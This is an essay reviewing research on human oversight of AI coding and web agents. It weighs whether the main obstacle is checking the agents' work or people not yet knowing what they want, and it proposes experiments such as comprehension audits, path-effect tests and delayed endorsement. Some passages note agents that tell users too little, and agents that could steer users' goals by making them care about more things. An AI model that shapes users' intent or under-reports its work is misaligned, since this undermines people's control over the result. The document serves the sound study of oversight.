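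Two of these take place before the agent has produced anything, whereas most earlier research treated oversight as watching and reviewing. This might support the intent view, since a developer who plans a task with an agent is helping to settle what the task is. But planning can also make evaluation easier, because a one-page plan is much quicker to check than the 3,000 lines of code that would follow from it. A developer who dreads reading the code has a good reason to argue about the plan instead. So even people who know exactly what they want might do a lot of co-planning.

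The researchers didn't measure how much time each kind of work took, but the developers they interviewed described difficulty reviewing code that agents had written. Some dealt with this by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A maintainer who relied on tests in this way for the warnings code in Cognition's benchmark would have missed the fault. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

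These were experienced people in well-resourced companies, and programmers probably know more precisely what they want from code than the secretary knows what she wants from a website. She could exercise some a priori control, for example by forbidding the agent to delete anything. Co-planning might help her more than it helps them, since reading a plan would raise questions she hadn't thought of. She would find post hoc review of the code almost impossible.

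### More work than anyone can read

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who spent all day reviewing would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. In practice she has much less time, because she also has to decide what the agents should do next.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI work will overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Its analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that code output had increased while human review comments per line had fallen. That fall could reflect better code, which needs fewer comments, rather than worse review. But the paper also quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".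 It cites experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. If this holds more widely, using AI can make people worse at reviewing work while also giving them more of it to review.

Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company can remove this bottleneck in development by reviewing less, but that makes oversight worse.

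Better tools can help people review long runs. Software can compare an agent's changes with the previous version line by line, but Casserini and colleagues point out that such comparisons can miss a gradual drift in the whole system. Fifty small changes to the recipe site might each look reasonable but together turn a simple archive into something only a programmer could maintain. Another AI can also read the run and summarise it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that his team had "really no choice" but to have one model read another's output, although people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier.

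A useful summary would help the secretary with intent by listing the choices that the agent made without asking, starting with those that would be hard to reverse. For evaluation, she would need to know which claims about the site someone has tested, and the agent that did the work is a poor source for that. A different model would be better, though it might share the agent's mistakes. In the study of web-browsing agents by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, listing the agent's assumptions prompted some people to disagree with them but barely improved their judgement of its answers, so such a list may help with intent but do little for evaluation.

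In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Between them, they must thoroughly understand its design, how it behaves and how they produced it, and be familiar with the main findings. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can. If they fail, they must stop work on the research, and on any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything.

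Because auditors examine only a sample, audits are much better at finding widespread ignorance than rare lapses. Suppose auditors test ten pieces of a team's work and always recognise a lack of understanding. If the team doesn't understand half of its work, the auditors have a 99.9% chance of finding out. If it doesn't understand one piece in ten, the chance is about 65%. A team with a single dangerous gap in its understanding will usually pass.

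People can also understand a piece of work and still miss its flaws, as maintainers do when they merge a vulnerability into code they know well. An audit also wouldn't establish where the team's intent came from. A researcher may explain very well why an experiment measures one thing and not another, even though the agent made that choice and she only learned the reasons afterwards. In the choice blindness experiments, people defended answers they had rejected a moment before. An auditor could ask what alternatives the team considered and when it chose between them.

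In AI research, there is better evidence that evaluation is getting harder than that forming a clear intent is. Researchers have counted lines of code, review comments and hours of agent work, but nobody has comparable data over time on how often people lack a settled intent. This may be partly because the things researchers have counted are easier to count.

Over a longer period, unformed intent could account for more of the difficulty. If the volume of work rises tenfold, a company can run ten times as many AI checkers, provided that it knows what they should check for and has good reason to trust them. It can't get ten times as many decisions from the same researchers. So wherever AI checkers become reliable, decisions that only people can make will take up more of the remaining effort. That reliability is hard to establish, though, because Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about work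 on which nobody knows whether the checkers are right. The number of decisions people need to make may also grow slowly, since a larger project may contain thousands of choices but still only a dozen that matter much to its owner.

### When the instructions run out

Someone has to decide what a model should do when its instructions don't cover a choice. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. It retired much of its detailed style guidance and organised the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

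Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value, but they are only a signal. If the secretary asks for "a recipe site like the one on my phone", and that site is full of advertisements, an agent that follows the new Spec should probably leave them out.

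This is a sensible rule for unstated intent, and it suits models that are good at inference. It gives less guidance when intent is unformed, because the secretary's values leave many choices open. The value of human agency is a reason to let her decide, but returning every open question to her would be useless, so the agent still has to judge which ones she would want to settle herself. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter, which might help them handle cases that nobody wrote down.

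The change may also make the models' own behaviour harder to evaluate. Anyone can check whether a model kept its answers to a 200-word limit, but a reviewer checking whether an agent served the secretary's values first has to know what those values are, and on some points she may not know herself.

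## What current oversight experiments can show

Researchers who test an oversight method need a standard for scoring the results, and the easiest way to get one is to write it before the test begins. In the first sandwiching experiment, for example, researchers scored non-experts against answer keys. This makes the scores easy to trust, but researchers who give everyone a standard can't find out how often people lack one. It therefore helps to know what the designers fixed in advance when interpreting an oversight experiment.

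### A website with its requirements already written

Most methods of scalable oversight help people judge work that already exists. Zhou and colleagues wanted to help earlier, because a misunderstanding takes more work to fix once an agent has built a website on it. Their method turns a one-line request into a tree of small decisions. The tree's five main branches are product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as speed, business rules, and user experience. Each branch divides into smaller topics, such as how the site should display its items.

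The AI works through these topics one at a time. It asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options, which is easier than writing a specification. She can also answer "don't care" if a topic doesn't matter to her, or "don't know" if she doesn't understand it. After each topic, the AI summarises what it has learned and revises the rest of the topic tree to fit. When no topics are left, it writes a detailed requirements document for the site.

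Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 cases. For each case, they collected the visible parts of a real website and public information about it, and a language model turned these into a requirements document. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, played a client who wanted exactly what the document described. The AI wrote its own requirements document, and its score is the share of the original's requirements that this document met, as judged by another language model.

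| Model | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models, and scores rose as the AI worked through more topics. Claude Opus 4.5 also built complete websites from some of the documents. It judged that the sites based on the tree met 66% of the requirements, compared with 34% for sites based on documents written without any questions.

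The size of GPT-5's improvement over free conversation is uncertain, though. It is hard to see how its overall score rose by 0.167 when its scores on the five parts of the document each rose by between 0.077 and 0.128. A plain average of the five parts rises by only 0.10, from 0.57 to 0.67.

Claude met about 60% of the requirements without asking any questions, and the tree added only two points. Recipe sites have a lot in common, so a capable model can guess much of what a client wants from one line. Claude and Gemini both did worse in free conversation than when they asked no questions. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models used different software when they asked no questions, but it suggests that asking more questions doesn't help if they are the wrong ones.

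The simulated client had its requirements before the AI asked the first question, so the experiment tests how well an AI can draw out unstated intent. The client could also answer "don't care" or "don't know", but the first expresses indifference and the second means that the client lacks the knowledge to answer, so neither suits someone who cares about a topic but hasn't made up her mind. The simulated client also never had to judge a finished website, so the experiment leaves out most of the difficulty of evaluation.

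To check the simulated client, Zhou and colleagues had human annotators read the same requirements documents and answer the AI's questions in 272 exchanges. The annotators agreed with each other only 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 matched their agreed answers 68% of the time. Two people with the same complete requirements would therefore have steered the AI differently on more than a quarter of the questions. Some of these disagreements may be misreadings, but others probably arose because the documents didn't contain an answer.

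Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert to work through ten cases with GPT-5. Scores again rose with more interaction, and the participant reported that the method "enables detailed and in-depth control". But the participant, too, had received the requirements beforehand, and so was passing on someone else's intent.

One of these cases shows how hard it would be to recognise unformed intent in ordinary use. The request was for a tool that monitors how fast a website loads around the world. The AI asked three questions and recommended an answer to each. The participant accepted the first two recommendations and answered the third question with "global coverage". The resulting document described maps and an alert centre but left out the command-line tool and programming interface that the requirements called for. We know the participant had an intent to convey because the researchers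 had supplied it. If the secretary of the recipe club had accepted two recommendations in the same way, it would be hard to tell whether she had no view, trusted the AI, or wanted to finish quickly.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a model to ask better questions by penalising it for every "don't care" it received. Its average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, and reached 0.559 when they added rewards based on the requirements. Fewer "don't care" answers from a simulated client should mean more relevant questions, because the document determines what the client cares about. But an AI could also reduce such answers from a real person by making her care about more things, as the daily contest did to the secretary.

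### A tree of undiscovered wishes

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, tried to simulate people who don't yet know what they want. In their example, a writer asks an AI for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft seems too neutral, so the writer asks for a "unique tone", but can't say what kind when the AI asks. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. The writer realises only after several more attempts that the essay should reveal a lot but stay restrained.

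Each simulated user has a set of wishes arranged from general to specific. One branch might run from "includes an animal" to "a pet", then "a cat", then "a tabby cat". At the start, the user knows only a few of the general wishes. A more specific wish becomes available once the user has discovered the one above it. If Iₜ is the set of wishes discovered by turn t, then

I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

which means that the set can grow but never lose a member.

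The user discovers an available wish at once if the AI asks about it directly or shows a draft that satisfies it. Near misses work more slowly. If the user would want a cat and the AI offers a dog, this adds 0.25 towards a random threshold between 0 and 1. Once the total passes the threshold, the wish becomes "emerging" and the user can hint at it, for example by asking for a smaller animal. After further near misses, the user can become able to state the wish.

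These rules explain why clarifying questions often fail in the simulation. "What type of pet?" doesn't mention a cat, so the user doesn't discover that wish and can't state it, since users may state only wishes they have discovered. "Would you like a cat?" works. This is a plausible account of some conversations, but the results can't confirm it, because Kim and colleagues wrote it into the simulation. A real person might think about the open question for a moment and say "a cat", but simulated users never discover anything by thinking.

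Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to help these users. Each response earned a point for every wish it uncovered and lost up to a point for being too long. The tasks were creative writing, technical writing and drawings made with code. In creative writing, the best of the trained Qwen models uncovered 45.2% of the wishes, compared with 39.0% for the original model when it was instructed to help the user explore. Llama improved from 38.2% to 42.4% in creative writing but did not improve in technical writing. These percentages exclude wishes that every model or no model uncovered, so they can be used to compare models but don't show what share of all wishes each model found.

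The original Qwen nearly always kept revising a single draft, even when the user's complaints were too vague to guide a revision, while the best of the trained versions alternated between offering several options and developing one of them. CollabLLM, an earlier model trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, did no better than the original Llama, as one would expect when users can't answer such questions.

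What the simulated users want is still fixed in advance. To make each tree, a language model listed the features of an existing story, article or drawing, made them vaguer step by step, and arranged the results in a hierarchy. Different drafts can change how fast a user moves through the tree, but no user starts to prefer a dog because the AI drew an appealing one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of intent rather than its construction. In effect, they adopt the sceptic's view that the secretary's tendency to react to a draft already amounts to a preference.

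The paper also reports a study in which 75 people each wrote a story, poem or personal essay on a topic from a list. Each person worked with the original Qwen, Qwen with instructions to help them explore, or a trained version. In the trained group, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the model with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the trained model's lead over the original is one person. But the trained model reached high ratings earlier in the conversation, and people who used it finished at least as quickly.

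Some participants felt that the trained model "knew my needs" or had anticipated what they were thinking. The model may have recognised a wish they already had, or they may have liked a suggestion and then taken it for their own idea, which Ram and colleagues call an *induced* intent. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody recorded what participants wanted before they started.

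Kim and colleagues' count of reversals is the most informative result for the dispute about intent. They assumed that users never abandon a wish once they have discovered it, and checked this against the 75 conversations. Only four contained a genuine reversal, such as a writer who asked for fantasy and then wanted the story "grounded in reality", or one who asked for free verse and then for rhyme. This is evidence that people seldom replace one standard with another during a short writing task. It is only weak evidence about how often they begin without a standard, because someone who starts with no view about rhyme and later wants it hasn't reversed anything.

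The count may also be too low. The researchers checked only conversations that a language model had flagged because they seemed to contain a reversal, so any reversals it missed were not counted. They also excluded people who tried one suggestion and then asked for another. This is reasonable, but some of those people may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

Short tasks also give people little time to change their minds. Participants spent about 15 minutes on average and had no further use for the poem. Suppose, for illustration, that a large project consists of 20 such sessions and that each has the same 5.3% chance of a reversal, independently of the others. The chance of at least one reversal in the whole project is then

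1 − (1 − 0.053)²⁰ ≈ 0.66

The true figure could be much lower if people change their minds less after the first few sessions, or higher if they discover problems only when they begin using what they asked for, and we can't determine which from a study of poems.

### Preferences that wait for a cue

Sometimes people want something only after they learn that it exists. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates can't ask for a shoe that has one, but may want it as soon as an agent mentions it. The benchmark *ACCORD* (2026) includes such *triggered* preferences in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. It also includes unstated requirements, flexible preferences, and preferences that are impossible to satisfy, such as a colour that is out of stock. In the last case, the agent has to find out what the user would accept instead.

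The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of scenarios. In shopping, the models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered preferences, but between 0.71 and 0.84 on ordinary requirements that the user hadn't mentioned. Telling the models to consider what they didn't know about the user's preferences made no consistent difference.

One reason may be that the agents told users too little about what they found. With standard instructions, Claude took an average of 23 actions in the online shop but sent the user only about two messages. It may have seen many features the user would have liked, but the user couldn't react to features it didn't mention.

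*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind for every model in both settings, but its scores don't fully support this. In travel, Claude scored 0.65 on triggered preferences and 0.61 on preferences that nobody could satisfy, and DeepSeek showed a larger gap in the same direction. A travel agent chooses from only about 14 options for each booking, compared with more than a million products in the shop, so it can satisfy a triggered preference by luck without mentioning it.

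A triggered preference looks like unformed intent to the agent because no general question will draw it out. But the simulated user's instructions already contain the preference, with a note to reveal it only if the agent mentions the relevant feature. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether agents tell people what they would need to know, but it fixes in advance what each user will want on hearing it.

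Tests of hidden or changing intent commonly set the user's intent in advance. *π-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants on long tasks, gives each simulated user a set of hidden intents and tracks what happens to each one. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) compares several benchmarks in which intent changes, and finds that the changes mostly follow a schedule or depend on particular outcomes. An agent can fail to notice such a change, but it can't affect what the user ends up wanting.

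### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated users can give misleading results even for unstated intent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. An agent that needs a client to volunteer information and complain about mistakes will therefore look better in simulation than it would with the secretary.

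In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks could also vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Compared with real people in four countries, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Many of the improvements in these experiments are smaller than nine points. Kim and colleagues repeated their test with different simulators, and their trained Llama kept a lead of 6% to 9% over the best alternative.

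A more realistic simulation wouldn't show how often people lack an intent, because its designers would have to decide how often the simulated people lack one before building it. They could instead leave the goal out of the instructions and let the language model form one during the conversation, but they would then be studying how language models form goals.

### Supplying a goal and an expert

An experiment could compare the two difficulties directly. Suppose researchers recruit people to each oversee an agent while it builds a website. Half, chosen at random, receive a settled goal in writing. Independently, a random half receive help from an expert who checks the site. A quarter therefore have both kinds of help and a quarter have neither. The table shows the share of projects that succeed in each group, using invented numbers.

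| | No expert checking | Expert checking |
|---|---|---|
| **No settled goal** | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **Settled goal** | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Expert checking adds only 0.05 when the goal is unsettled, compared with 0.25 once it is settled. The expert can tell the secretary that strangers can read the recipes, but can't say whether this is a fault until she decides who the site is for.

For people with no help, the missing goal limits success most, since supplying it adds 0.20 to the success rate and supplying the expert adds 0.05. People who already have a goal need expert checking. The two kinds of help also do more together than their separate effects suggest. The goal alone multiplies the success rate by 1.4 and the expert alone multiplies it by 1.1, so applying both factors would give a rate of 0.77. The invented figure for both is 0.95, because the expert can also use the written goal to decide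 what to look for.

Results like these would explain how two groups of researchers could do sound work and still disagree. One group might test people on exam questions, where everyone knows what counts as a right answer, and find that expert checking adds 0.25. The other might study people with vague requests and find that it adds 0.05. Each might conclude that the other has misjudged how much checking matters, even though their results differ only because they studied different rows of the table.

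The experiment would need about 150 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that checking helps more when the goal is settled, if the true success rates were those in the table. The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people each. In the last of these, a list of requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster. Such a list may help people both decide what they want and check the work, and a crossed design could separate these effects.

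The design has a serious flaw, however, because the researchers need a source for the settled goal. They could write requirements for an imaginary club and give half the participants the full document and the rest a one-line summary. Those with the summary would probably do worse, but only because the researchers had withheld a goal that already existed. This would repeat the test by Zhou and colleagues with people instead of a simulated client.

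If participants bring their own projects, there may be no goal to supply. The secretary hasn't decided whether strangers may read the recipes, so a document that settles the question would contain someone else's decision. An interviewer could help her decide, but the interviewer's examples might influence her decision. The experiment would then measure the effect of having that particular goal, and she might have formed a different one with another interviewer.

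Scoring is just as difficult. A success rate of 0.50 means that half of the sites met the standard, but participants without a settled goal have no complete standard. Researchers could judge each site by what its owner wants at the end, much as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their criteria to follow participants' changes. But a site could then succeed because its owner had lowered her demands.

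The crossed design is still useful where a goal exists. If people describe their projects as fully specified, those who think evaluation is the limit would expect a written goal to help very little and expert checking to help a lot. If the written goal still helped a great deal, it would mean people had specified less than they thought.

### Changing what people see first

Researchers can avoid this flaw by varying which draft people see first, because they then don't have to supply a goal. Fourati and colleagues expect that when an AI helps form people's goals, similar people may end up with different goals after seeing different but equally reasonable proposals.

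Suppose researchers repeat the comparison of a private archive and a public site with 200 clubs that are about to commission their first website. They show the archive first to the secretaries of 100 clubs, chosen at random, and the public site first to the other 100. Each secretary then sees the remaining version, with the same recipes and the same list of advantages and drawbacks, and states which kind of site her club should have. In the group that saw the archive first, 70 choose the archive and 30 choose the public site. In the other group, 30 choose the archive and 70 choose the public site. The *path effect* is the difference between the shares that choose the archive:

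0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.13 in either direction.

Someone whose intent was merely unstated would choose the same site in either order. Ordinary changes of mind don't explain the difference either, because they should be equally common in both groups. Random assignment therefore deals with one of Fourati and colleagues' main worries about recognising target emergence. It would also test Ram and colleagues' claim that a different set of options would have produced a different intent. Their review relied on published descriptions of systems, which don't reveal what was in users' minds.

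Researchers could use Kim and colleagues' simulated users to check the method. In a long enough conversation, these users should reach the ends of their trees whatever the AI shows them first, so researchers should find almost no path effect among them if the analysis is sound.

An effect of 0.40 means that the order determined the choice of at least 40% of the secretaries. The true share could be higher, because some people may react against whatever they see first. If 70% always chose the site they saw first and 30% always chose the site they saw second, the results would be the same, but the order would have determined everyone's choice. For the same reason, a path effect of zero wouldn't prove that everyone began with a settled intent.

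Both groups have to see the same options by the end. If half of the secretaries never learned that a private archive was possible, a difference in their choices might show only that they lacked information. Even an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others people prefer. Fourati and colleagues mention the *compromise effect*, in which people find an option more attractive once it lies between two others. A modest archive may look better beside an elaborate one with a separate password for every recipe.

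People who don't care can also produce a path effect. If the researchers varied the shade of grey in the page footer, most secretaries would probably accept whichever they saw first. The researchers could identify these people by offering each secretary a small payment to take the other version. Indifferent secretaries should accept, while those who now have a firm intent should refuse.

The order might also change what people say without changing what they want, as the method of asking may have done with the student who priced bets. To check, the researchers could ask both groups again a month later, before anyone builds a site. If the groups no longer differ, the order probably had only a passing influence. If they still differ, that is much better evidence that what the secretaries saw helped to form their intent.

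Even a large and lasting path effect wouldn't show that unformed intent is what limits oversight, because the secretaries might have lacked an intent at first but formed a firm one after looking at two drafts for ten minutes. So the researchers would also need to record how long people take to settle on a goal and how well they can then check a site against it. They could plant a fault that violates the goal each secretary has just stated, such as a private archive that strangers can open through an old link, and count how many secretaries find it. If most secretaries settled on a goal within an hour but missed the fault, evaluation would be the more serious difficulty for these clubs. Unformed intent would be the more serious difficulty if they found the fault easily but were still changing their goals after several weeks.

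### Asking again after people have used the result

Researchers also need a way to score projects that began without a settled goal. One option is *delayed endorsement*, which means asking people after a few months whether they still stand by what they chose. This doesn't require a written goal at the start, and it gives people time to live with their choice before judging it. Kim and colleagues asked for ratings during and just after a short session, so participants had little time to come to regret their choices.

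A single rating would mix the two difficulties. Fourati and colleagues separate a person's endorsement of a target from her satisfaction with how well the result meets it. The researchers could therefore ask the secretary whether the club still wants a private archive and whether the site works well as one. If she no longer wants an archive, she may have settled on the wrong goal. If she still wants one but the site doesn't keep strangers out, she approved work that didn't meet her goal.

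She can answer the question about the site only from what she has noticed. A site with badly stored passwords will seem to work well until someone breaks in. Delayed endorsement therefore can't replace an expert's inspection, and using it alone would make evaluation look easier than it is.

People's goals also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that preferences can shift over months as people's lives change, which is a problem for tests that assume they are fixed. The club might double its membership and decide to publish a cookbook. If 20% of clubs change their goals for such reasons within three months, even a perfect agent would get an endorsement rate of only 80%. Comparing randomly chosen groups helps, because outside events should affect them about equally.

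Missing replies could distort the results more. Suppose 60 of 100 clubs reply to the survey and 54 of them endorse their choice. The endorsement rate is 90% among the clubs that replied, but it would be 54% overall if the other 40 had all abandoned their sites. The researchers could at least find out how many had done so by checking which sites are still in use.

Waiting may also help hide an agent's influence on what people want. After three months, the secretary is less likely to remember which ideas came from the agent. She will also have spent those months uploading recipes, which gives her a reason to think she chose well.

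High endorsement rates can mislead, as in the example of the 200 clubs. Suppose that after three months, 90% of the clubs with archives and 90% of those with public sites endorse the site they have. For at least 40% of the clubs, the order of the two drafts still decided which kind of site they got. Delayed endorsement would show that most clubs can be happy with the goal they ended up with, but a club that chose an archive might have been just as happy with a public site.
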